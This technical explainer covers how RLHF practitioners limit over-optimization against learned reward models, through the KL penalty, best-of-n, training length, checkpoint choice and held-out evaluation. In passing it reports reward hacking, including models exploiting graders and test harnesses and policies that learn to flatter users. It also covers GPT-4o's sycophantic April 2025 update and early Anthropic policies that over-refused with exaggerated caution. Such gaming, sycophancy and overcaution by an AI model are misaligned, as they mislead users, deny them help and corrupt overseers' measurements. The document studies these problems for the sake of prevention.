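# How practitioners set the strength of optimization against learned reward models

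## Reward models, over-optimization and the settings that limit it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for tuning a language model toward responses that people prefer. Because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, developers show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a reward model to predict those choices. They then tune the language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

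The reward model's score is a proxy for the quality that developers want, which researchers call the gold reward. The two usually rise together at first, but beyond some point the score keeps rising while the quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls this over-optimization. Every project that tunes against a reward model therefore has to decide how strongly to optimize, and does so, deliberately or by default, through four settings: the weight on a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, the number of candidate responses to choose among, the number of training steps, and which saved version of the model to keep.

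### How comparisons become a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every item a hidden strength and assumes that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the gap between their strengths. Write x for the prompt, y_c for the response that the labeler chose, y_r for the one that the labeler rejected, and r(x, y) for the score. The loss on one comparison is then

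loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean a predicted 50% chance that the labeler picks either response. A lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training lowers the average loss by raising the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for the whole response, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes.

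The reward model's loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it, and the scores have no natural zero. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) shifted the scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0. The scale of the scores also depends on how predictable the labelers' choices were and how confidently the reward model fits them, so a one-point gain may not mean the same thing on two reward models.

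The reward model's score differs from what people want for several reasons, some of which lie in the labels. A labeler may choose a response that only looks right. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. Careful people also disagree. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Labelers are also paid workers in a controlled setting, so even a perfect record of their choices may not match the preferences of the eventual users. The reward model adds its own errors. Lambert's *Lecture 9* separates approximation error, where the model cannot fit the preferences exactly, from estimation error, where it overfits the comparisons it was trained on.

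Optimization makes these errors worse because it selects for them. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent random noise. The top-scoring response is then partly good and partly lucky. If quality and noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Gao and colleagues point out that such noise shrinks the gain in quality but never reverses it.

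A reversal, in which quality falls while the reward score keeps rising, needs another explanation. One suspected cause is errors that appear once responses leave the range the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may have learned to score length, and it will keep doing so where extra text no longer helps. Developers therefore have a reason to watch how far the policy has moved from its starting point, even though distance is not what they care about.

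### Over-optimization and overfitting

Over-optimization is easy to confuse with overfitting, but the two have different remedies. An overfit model has memorized its training examples, so it does well on them and badly on new examples of the same task, by the same measure. An over-optimized policy may generalize well, earning high scores from the reward model on prompts it has never seen, but those scores no longer track quality. Lambert calls this a measurement problem rather than a generalization problem.

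Scoring the policy's responses to prompts kept out of training with the same reward model is a reasonable test for overfitting. It is nearly useless for detecting over-optimization, because the score will look good on those prompts too. Detecting over-optimization requires a held-out measure, which is a measure of quality other than the reward used in training, such as human ratings, a second reward model or a benchmark.

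Overfitting and over-optimization are related. Gao and colleagues note that overfitting can count as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In overfitting, the proxy is the score on a finite sample. A reward model that has overfitted its comparisons also has more errors for the policy to exploit.

### The penalized objective and its solution

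The standard defence is to penalize movement away from a reference policy, usually the model from which tuning starts. The usual yardstick is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ], with y drawn from π

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x. Practitioners sample responses from the policy, divide each one's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference, and average the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If every response is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference, the policy has moved log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

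Training then maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is an average over training prompts and over the policy's own responses to them, and r is the reward model's score. The KL coefficient β sets the exchange rate between the two terms. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe it as fixing how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from the reference. In most implementations the reward arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty falls on every token along the way, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out.

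Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy's responses varied and to keep them close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. The first purpose would still matter if the reward model were perfect. Korbak and colleagues show that maximizing reward alone has a degenerate optimum, in which the policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or splits it among the top-scoring responses if several tie.

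With the penalty in place, the best possible policy has a closed form:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results are then rescaled to make the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

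β strongly affects how much the policy favours higher-scoring responses. If the reference policy assigns equal probability to two responses whose scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring one gets about 52% of their combined probability at β = 10 and 73% at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to 1. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its score.

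Because the solution depends only on the ratio r/β, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A value of β copied from another project is therefore of little use unless the two reward models score on similar scales. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, is derived from the same solution and has the same β parameter.

The penalty has limits that no choice of β removes. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats it as a last-resort hedge that "does not repair the proxy itself", because the policy still maximizes a faulty score, only within a smaller region. Staying near the reference policy also limits quality if that policy is poor, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) weighs this drawback against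 the danger of setting β too low.

*ARMOR* (2026) describes a subtler gap as well. The penalty is heavy for responses that are unlikely under the reference policy, but light for a policy that narrows onto a few behaviors the reference already shows. Suppose one in ten of the reference policy's responses flatters the user. A policy that flatters every time, and is otherwise unchanged, is only 2.3 nats from the reference.

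### Four settings that limit movement

All four settings limit how far the tuned model ends up from the reference policy. They do this through different mechanisms, so a developer cannot simply swap one for another.

The KL coefficient, β, sets the penalty per unit of divergence but does not cap the total. How far the policy moves from its starting point also depends on how much reward it can gain and how long training runs. Stiennon and colleagues trained three policies at β = 0.05 against different reward models, and they finished 14, 18 and 19 nats from their starting points. A developer who wants a cap has to set a divergence budget, K, and adjust β during training to stay within it.

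**The number of samples.** Best-of-n involves no training of the policy at all. The system draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them, and returns the one with the highest score. Choosing the winner still changes the distribution of what users see, so best-of-n has a divergence from the reference too, and the usual formula for it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. The formula follows from ranking every possible response by score and describing each by its percentile u, which is uniform between 0 and 1 for a random draw. The highest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), and the average logarithm of that density is the formula above. The result depends only on the order of the scores, so n (unlike β) keeps its meaning when the scale of the reward model changes.

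Papers commonly calculate this figure from the formula instead of measuring the divergence. Stiennon and colleagues did so for their best-of-n policies, and *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) did the same for a best-of-64 system. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound. It is close to the true divergence when the n draws are unlikely to contain repeats, which is a fair assumption for long responses, but it can be far too high for short ones. In their example, the model has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

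The KL divergence of best-of-n grows slowly because it is logarithmic in n. Once n is large, each doubling adds only about 0.7 nats and doubles the compute needed for generation. Reaching 14 nats, the lowest KL divergence of any policy in the β = 0.05 group, would take more than three million samples per prompt. This is weak evidence of which method optimizes harder, however, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, and they warn against using KL to compare the two.

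The number of training steps affects how far the policy moves from its starting point, because each reinforcement learning step builds on the changes made by the previous ones. According to Gao and colleagues, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps when there is no KL penalty, so doubling the length of a run about quadruples the divergence. A penalty slows this growth as the policy nears the solution given above. Many runs stop well short of that solution, and in those runs the step count limits movement at least as much as β does. The learning rate and batch size also affect how much each step changes the policy.

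During training, developers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, then choose one to keep afterwards. Keeping an early checkpoint can yield the same model as stopping training early, but it lets the developer compare candidates on a held-out measure before choosing. Every candidate comes from the same run, so if that run went wrong from the start, choosing a different checkpoint won't fix the problem.

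### Learned rewards and checkable rewards

Much recent training scores some responses with a program instead of a reward model. In this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the program compares a mathematical answer with the known one or runs code against tests. The training loop is the same, but the reward has different kinds of errors. Moving far from the reference policy does not in itself make the program's check less reliable, because a correct answer remains correct however odd the reasoning that led to it. A reward model may become less reliable as the policy moves away, because it learned to score responses only from its training comparisons.

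Practitioners' choices reflect this difference. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert judges verifiable rewards much less prone to over-optimization and reports that recipes for reasoning models often drop the KL penalty. Among recent Chinese models, GLM-5's recipe removed the penalty, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Models also learn to pass programmatic checks without solving the task, by exploiting graders and test harnesses, but fixing this calls for a better checker more than a tighter constraint on the policy.

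Those recipes are not evidence that β = 0 is safe with a learned reward, and learned rewards are still in use. According to Lambert, the published recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a prominent reasoning model, ends with a stage that combines checkable rewards for reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences.

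## Measuring where more optimization stops helping

The peak is the amount of optimization at which the gold reward is highest. To find it, a team has to apply a held-out measure at several strengths of optimization and see where the score starts to fall. Good measures take a lot of resources, and those that take fewer tend to make the same mistakes as the proxy. Near the peak, the differences between settings are also often too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

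### An experiment with a known gold reward

Human ratings cost too much to collect at dozens of points along every training run, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of people. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, and defined its score as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

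The policy was usually a 1.2-billion-parameter model from the GPT-3 family, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The researchers optimized it using either best-of-n, with up to 60,000 samples per prompt, or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. They ran PPO without a KL penalty except in one set of runs. With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing.

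That smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, the one with the highest score from a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top-scoring response was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. Most people would call the sponge the right answer, so the gold model has errors too.

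### Two laws for the gold reward

Gao and colleagues summarized the curves with two formulas in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The square root comes from earlier work at Anthropic, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that reward rose roughly linearly with √KL for much of training. They explain that KL is zero at the starting policy and cannot be negative, so a small change to the policy raises KL in proportion to the square of the change, while reward rises in proportion to the change itself.

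For best-of-n, the gain in gold reward over the starting policy is

R = d(a − b·d)

Here a is the initial rate of gain, and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The slope of the curve, a − 2b·d, is zero at d = a/(2b), where the gain peaks at a²/(4b) and the KL is a²/(4b²). At twice that d, or four times the KL, the gain is back to zero.

If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL of 4 nats. This corresponds to about 147 samples under the best-of-n KL formula.

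| Samples (n) | KL (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

This curve is flat near its peak. A d that is 20% above or below the best value still gives 96% of the maximum gain, so in this example any n between about 34 and 860 is nearly as good as 147. A team using best-of-n therefore has little reason to locate the peak exactly, but it does need to know whether its n is far past the peak.

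For reinforcement learning the law is

R = d(a − b·log d)

with its own values of a and b. The slope is now a − b − b·log d, which is zero at d = exp(a/b − 1). There the gain is b·d. Because a/b sits inside an exponential, the position of the peak is very sensitive to it. With a = 1 and b = 0.5 the peak is at 7.4 nats, and with b = 0.4 it is at 20. The same change in b would move a best-of-n peak only from 1 nat to 1.6. Anyone who fits the law to the early part of a reinforcement learning run, hoping to forecast the peak, will therefore find that a small error in b becomes a large error in the forecast.

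The evidence for the best-of-n law is also stronger than for the reinforcement learning law. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law's form from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, then ran the experiment out to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the prediction held. They also tested how well the reinforcement learning law extrapolates, but made no comparable prediction in advance. They note that this law probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, so their results can't be used to infer the peak from the proxy curve alone.

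### What moves the peak

Larger reward models delay over-optimization. As the reward model grew, b fell smoothly for both methods, so the gold reward peaked at a higher value and after more optimization. For reinforcement learning, a stayed about the same at every size.

More preference data also helped, though a and b varied less smoothly with data size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons left the gold reward unchanged, while one pass over four times as many raised it substantially. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) has since proposed a single law linking the number of comparisons to the useful divergence budget. Gao and colleagues also suspected that reward models with equal validation loss would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and data. This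 would be useful because a team knows the validation loss before it tunes anything, but they found only weak evidence for it.

Policy size mattered less than expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from tuning than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL. If that held generally, a team could find the peak with a small policy and reuse that KL for a large one, but two sizes are weak evidence that it does.

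Fresh labels should move the peak further out. Suppose a team covers a total distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on new comparisons before each. Gao and colleagues assume that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Each round then gains (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The best distance from the start, d, is k times what it is with one reward model. The researchers did not test this and expect it to fail once the rounds become very short.

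The shape of these curves is probably more likely than the exact numbers to apply to other setups, because the gold labels had none of the noise or mistakes of human choices and all the models were from the GPT-3 family. Gao and colleagues add that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the scaling laws might not hold for policies that could.

### Is the KL penalty only early stopping?

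In their runs with a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues varied β and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Penalized runs followed the same curve of gold reward against KL as unpenalized runs but settled at a lower KL. The researchers compare this effect to early stopping. At the same KL, penalized policies earned more proxy reward but no more gold reward.

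If this result holds generally, a team could drop the penalty and pick a good checkpoint instead. Gao and colleagues warn that the result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", and they mostly used default settings for PPO. PPO also restrains every update, even without a penalty, which slows the growth of KL. The researchers could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty.

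Other work disagrees with the early-stopping interpretation. Lambert writes in *Over Optimization* that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL but requires more training steps. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In its experiment, lowering β in stages gave notably better results than a fixed β, and moving the reference policy forward at each stage did better still. In theory, the two staged schemes have the same best policy at every stage, provided each stage converges. Since they performed differently, how the penalty acts during training seems to matter, as well as where the policy converges.

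### Why KL cannot compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning

Lambert reads Gao and colleagues' curves as showing that reinforcement learning uses about ten times as much KL divergence as best-of-n sampling to go through the same rise and fall in gold-standard reward.

KL measures every change in the policy's output, including changes unrelated to reward. Suppose the reference policy opens one response in a thousand with a certain stock phrase, and the tuned policy always opens with it, then continues as the reference would. The tuned policy's KL from the reference is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is more than that of best-of-1,000, yet its answers may be no better or worse. Best-of-n makes few such changes because it only picks among the reference policy's own responses by score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters thousands of times, and side effects accumulate. Gao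 and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change can also alter behavior a great deal while adding little KL.

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead of KL. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two rewards at first and then reached a higher gold peak. A team can therefore compare the methods by proxy reward, as long as both use the same reward model. It should not use the KL at the peak of a best-of-n sweep, which needs no training, as the divergence budget for PPO.

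### Choosing a held-out measure

Outside such experiments, teams have no gold reward and have to choose a substitute. A useful substitute is practical to apply at many optimization strengths and errs on different responses from those the proxy overrates.

| Measure | Cost | Errors in common with the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Second preference model, trained on the other half of the comparisons | No new labels, but the proxy gets half the data | Labelers' biases; blind spots of the shared base model |
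| Larger reward model | One more model to train and run | Labelers' biases, if it learns from the same comparisons |
| LLM judge | A fee for each response | A taste for long, confident answers |
| Benchmark with known answers | Mostly computing time | Few, but it covers only some of what users want |
| Human raters | Pay and time for each comparison | Whatever misled the original labelers |

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split their comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half, calling one the "train" model and the other the "test" model. They then tuned policies against the train model and scored them with both. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the train model gave higher scores. Larger preference models were more robust.

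This method is good at revealing errors that one model picked up from its half of the data, but poor at revealing errors that come from patterns in both halves. If the crowdworkers favored long answers, both models will score long answers higher, and Bai and colleagues caution that the two may have "correlated robustness failures". After the scores separate, the test model's score may keep rising at a slower rate, and on this measure the peak comes only when that score starts to fall.

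They also had crowdworkers compare snapshots from training, and the gains were much smaller than the preference model predicted. Much of the discrepancy came from the prompts. During training, the policy wrote one response at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, but in the crowdworker comparisons, the models under test wrote every response. A held-out measure can therefore be misleading just because its prompts differ from those in real use.

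A single average can also obscure the fact that two qualities peak at different points in training. Some of Anthropic's earlier policies answered every remotely sensitive question with exaggerated caution, for example by recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness while still under-optimizing helpfulness. No single stopping point suits both qualities in such a run, and they responded by changing the mix of prompts.

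Using a larger reward model as the held-out measure most directly imitates Gao and colleagues' setup, but their experiment treated the larger model's scores as correct by definition, while in practice a larger model still makes errors, just fewer of them. A team with enough compute to run the larger model on every training response will usually do better to train against it, and will then need another held-out measure.

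In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) separated the proxy judge from the gold judge by cost. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to satisfy written lists of criteria for medical answers, with the small model GPT-4o mini as the proxy judge. Every 20 steps, they also graded responses to 1,000 health questions with the gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak by step 600. The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues described thus also occurs when the proxy is a language model with a checklist.

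Yang and colleagues argue that bias in the stronger judge cannot explain this. A judge that always scores 5 points too high raises the whole curve by 5 points and leaves the peak where it was. This is a good reason to trust the location of a curve's peak more than its height. The argument fails if the judge's errors change as the policy changes, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) describes this problem, which arises because each new version of a model produces different outputs for the same fixed judge to assess. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider, and underrate more accurate ones. A judge may therefore miss part of a real improvement as the policy's accuracy approaches its own.

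Using several judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes on preference pairs with trusted labels. Across ten judges built from five open-weight models, the average correlation between errors was 0.21. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is about 3.5 here. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth 1.4 independent judges. Differences in strength lowered the correlation more than differences in company, which had little effect. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. This gives some support for pairing a small training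 judge with a much stronger held-out one, though the test didn't include responses optimized against either judge.

No amount of agreement among judges can rule out an error they all share, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Suppose all the judges add half a point for a confident tone. Their scores would be the same if confidence really were worth half a point and the judges had no bias. A team can't distinguish these cases from the scores alone, so it needs other evidence. Afrin and Shihab recommend combining sources that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge.

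Benchmarks with known answers are the easiest outside evidence to get, but their scores can move in the opposite direction from preference. Lambert quotes the 2023 report on Alibaba's Qwen models, in which preference tuning improved human ratings but lowered benchmark scores. He also says that gains on chat benchmarks with LLM judges do not bring proportional gains in real use. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 chose to release a checkpoint with better mathematics, coding and reasoning scores over the ones that chat judges rated highest.

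Human ratings are the closest measure of the quality developers want, and a team should reserve them for the final few candidates. The raters are not fully independent of the proxy, because it was trained on the judgments of people like them. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* cites evidence that training a model on human feedback can make people more likely to accept its wrong answers. Raters who know the subject or have time to check facts guard against this better than a larger number of hurried raters.

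### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose a team wants to know whether one value of β is better than another, and the better one would win 52% of comparisons. With the usual 5% significance level, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power), the number of comparisons is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² · 0.25 / δ² ≈ 1.96/δ²

Here δ is the distance of the win rate from 50%, 0.25 is the variance of a fair coin flip, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the numbers of standard errors required by the significance level and the power. Detecting a 52% win rate (δ = 0.02) takes about 4,900 judgments, a 55% win rate about 780, and a 60% win rate about 200. These figures assume independent judgments without ties.

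Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses 90% power, which raises the number of judgments needed to detect a 52% win rate to about 6,600. He finds that many comparisons on public preference datasets are too small for the differences they are meant to detect, and warns that an inconclusive result often reflects too few judgments and is weak evidence that the models are equal. He recommends collecting a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments, estimating δ from it and then calculating the full number. A pilot that small gives only a rough estimate, since with 50 judgments the margin of error on the win rate is about 14 percentage points either way.

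Neighboring settings near the peak are even harder to separate. In the best-of-n example, n = 34 and n = 147 differ by 0.04 points of gold reward. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that is a win rate of about 51%, which would take nearly 20,000 comparisons to detect. Choosing the wrong one loses just as little, so with a limited budget it makes sense to compare widely spaced settings and look for a large drop. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proposes collecting human judgments only until the evidence supports a clear winner, which saves the most judgments when the gap is wide.

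Trying many settings also makes the best one look better than it is. Suppose ten settings each have a true win rate of 50% against the same baseline, and a team compares each with that baseline 500 times. Each measured win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The highest of ten independent measurements will on average be 1.5 standard errors too high, so the apparent winner will score about 53.4%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The same bias arises when best-of-n selects the highest of several noisy rewards, and it affects choosing n by calibration as much as choosing β.

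*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the top scores on 14 public benchmark leaderboards were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks with 173 entries, the estimate was 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. A sweep over β has fewer candidates than a leaderboard, but they are closer in quality, which makes this overestimation worse.

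The simplest remedy is to choose the setting on half of the prompts and report its score on the other half. Xu and colleagues used such splits to check their statistical correction. Without the correction, the winners' scores were 2.38 points too high on average. Splitting gives an unbiased score for the chosen setting, but it does not make the choice itself more accurate.

When there are too few prompts to split, a team can lower its estimate of the winner's lead. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) does this for systems that repeatedly generate changes to themselves and keep the best one. It compares the spread of the candidates' scores with the spread that noise alone would produce. If the measured win rates have a variance of 8 squared percentage points and noise accounts for 5, only 3/8 of the winner's lead over the average is likely to be real. A measured lead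 of 4 points would then be adjusted to 1.5 points.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A large sample does not help if the measure has the same fault as the reward. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

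According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI account, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

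OpenAI had several held-out measures. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on releases tested for sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new version. But OpenAI's A/B tests count the thumbs-up rate among those reactions, and the update had added the same kind of signal to the reward. A policy that had learned to earn approval through flattery would therefore do well on both the reward and the thumbs-up rate in the test.

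The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said that the model "felt" slightly off. They had no score to counter the positive numbers, and OpenAI launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The case is clearer evidence of a measurement failure than of a point where more optimization stopped helping. OpenAI has not published the reward weights, the KL coefficient or any results from earlier checkpoints, so outsiders cannot tell whether weaker optimization would have prevented the problem or whether the new mix of rewards was wrong from the start. The company responded by changing its evaluations. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions, even when A/B results look good.

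## Setting the KL coefficient in reinforcement learning

A team has to pick the KL coefficient β before training starts, when it knows least about how the policy will behave. Some teams copy a value from an earlier project. Others train the same policy at several values of β and compare the results on a held-out measure. A team can also adjust β automatically during training, change it on a schedule, or set it to zero and rely on other restraints.

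### Steering toward a target KL

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tuned GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize articles. They found that β gave them poor control over KL divergence, because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different values. If one run ends at 5 nats and another at 15, a difference in quality between them may only reflect how far each has moved from the original model.

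For some experiments they therefore fixed the distance and let β vary. They measured the policy's KL as training went on and adjusted β in two steps:

error = clip( (KL − K)/K, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

Here K is the target. The first line expresses the distance from the target as a fraction of the target and limits that fraction to 20% in either direction. The second line raises β when the policy has moved too far and lowers it when the policy has not moved far enough.

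If the target KL is 10 nats and the measured KL is 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 15 nats the error would be 0.5, but the limit cuts it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, the maximum per update. At that rate, doubling β takes 35 updates and a tenfold increase takes 117. The runs on story continuation had about 2,000 batches, so a controller that updates once per batch has time to correct a badly chosen starting value. The controller multiplies β instead of adding to it, so β stays positive and the controller works equally well whether the right value is near 0.001 or near 1.

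The controller lowers β when the KL is below the target and raises it when the KL is above. Training starts at a KL of zero, so β falls by 2% per update at first, and after 100 such updates it is at 13% of its starting value. If the policy then starts to move quickly, it can overshoot the target before β recovers. The controller will also cause a policy with little left to gain to drift out to the target, which a true cap on the KL would not do.

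Ziegler and colleagues set KL targets of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. For summarization they went back to a fixed β, using 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. If gold reward depends only on KL, as Gao and colleagues found in their penalized runs, then the KL target is a more direct control than β. But the controller does not determine the right target, so a team still has to measure quality at several targets to find where it peaks.

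Most later projects dropped the adaptive KL controller. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) compared its own PPO code with four other open implementations and found that only one of the five used an adaptive controller.

### What sweeps have found

The most direct human evidence on β comes from InstructGPT. OpenAI trained policies at a range of values and had people rate the responses. Ratings were best at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. β mattered even though these runs also mixed in updates on ordinary pretraining text, which, like the KL penalty, helped keep the policy near its starting point.

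OpenAI also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could prevent the losses that tuning caused on reading-comprehension benchmarks. It raised β to 2, 100 times the default, on a 1.3-billion-parameter model without the pretraining updates. The losses remained and the reward dropped sharply. Mixing in enough pretraining text reversed the losses. A high β is therefore a poor way to protect a particular skill, because it restrains useful changes along with harmful ones.

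Ivison and colleagues found that the best KL coefficient, β, depends on the reward model. They tuned Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model, against reward models of 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, trying β values of 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325 and 0.05. With the smaller reward model, average performance on 11 benchmarks dropped sharply as β fell. With the larger one, performance held up better and was highest at a lower β. They chose 0.05 for the smaller reward model and 0.0325 for the larger. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models withstand more optimization.

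The best value of β in that sweep depended on the benchmark. The lowest β gave the highest scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses with GPT-4 as the judge, but lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with known answers. The reward models had been trained on GPT-4's preferences, so optimizing harder against them also raised the scores GPT-4 gave as a judge. A team that tuned β on AlpacaEval 2 alone would have chosen the lowest value and lost mathematical ability without noticing.

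Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, swept the KL coefficient over a wider range, testing 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. They trained two small open models to summarize Reddit posts and used a larger reward model as the gold judge. The best value was 0.01 for Pythia 1B and 0.1 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. The task and the gold judge were the same, but each policy had a proxy reward model built from its own base model, and Pythia trained for 2,000 steps while Qwen trained for 500. The tenfold difference could therefore come from the base model, the proxy reward model or the length of training. They could not run a sweep for two larger policies, and used 0.005 and 0.01.

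Even the best β in the sweep did not prevent over-optimization. At β = 0.01, Pythia's gold reward peaked at a KL of about 100 nats and then declined. By the end of training, Pythia won 21% of comparisons with human-written summaries, up from 16% before tuning. Qwen2.5 1.5B did worse on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where its win rate fell from 38% to 27% at the β the researchers had selected. A sweep compares policies after a fixed number of steps, so if every run has passed its peak by then, the selected policy is the one that has degraded least.

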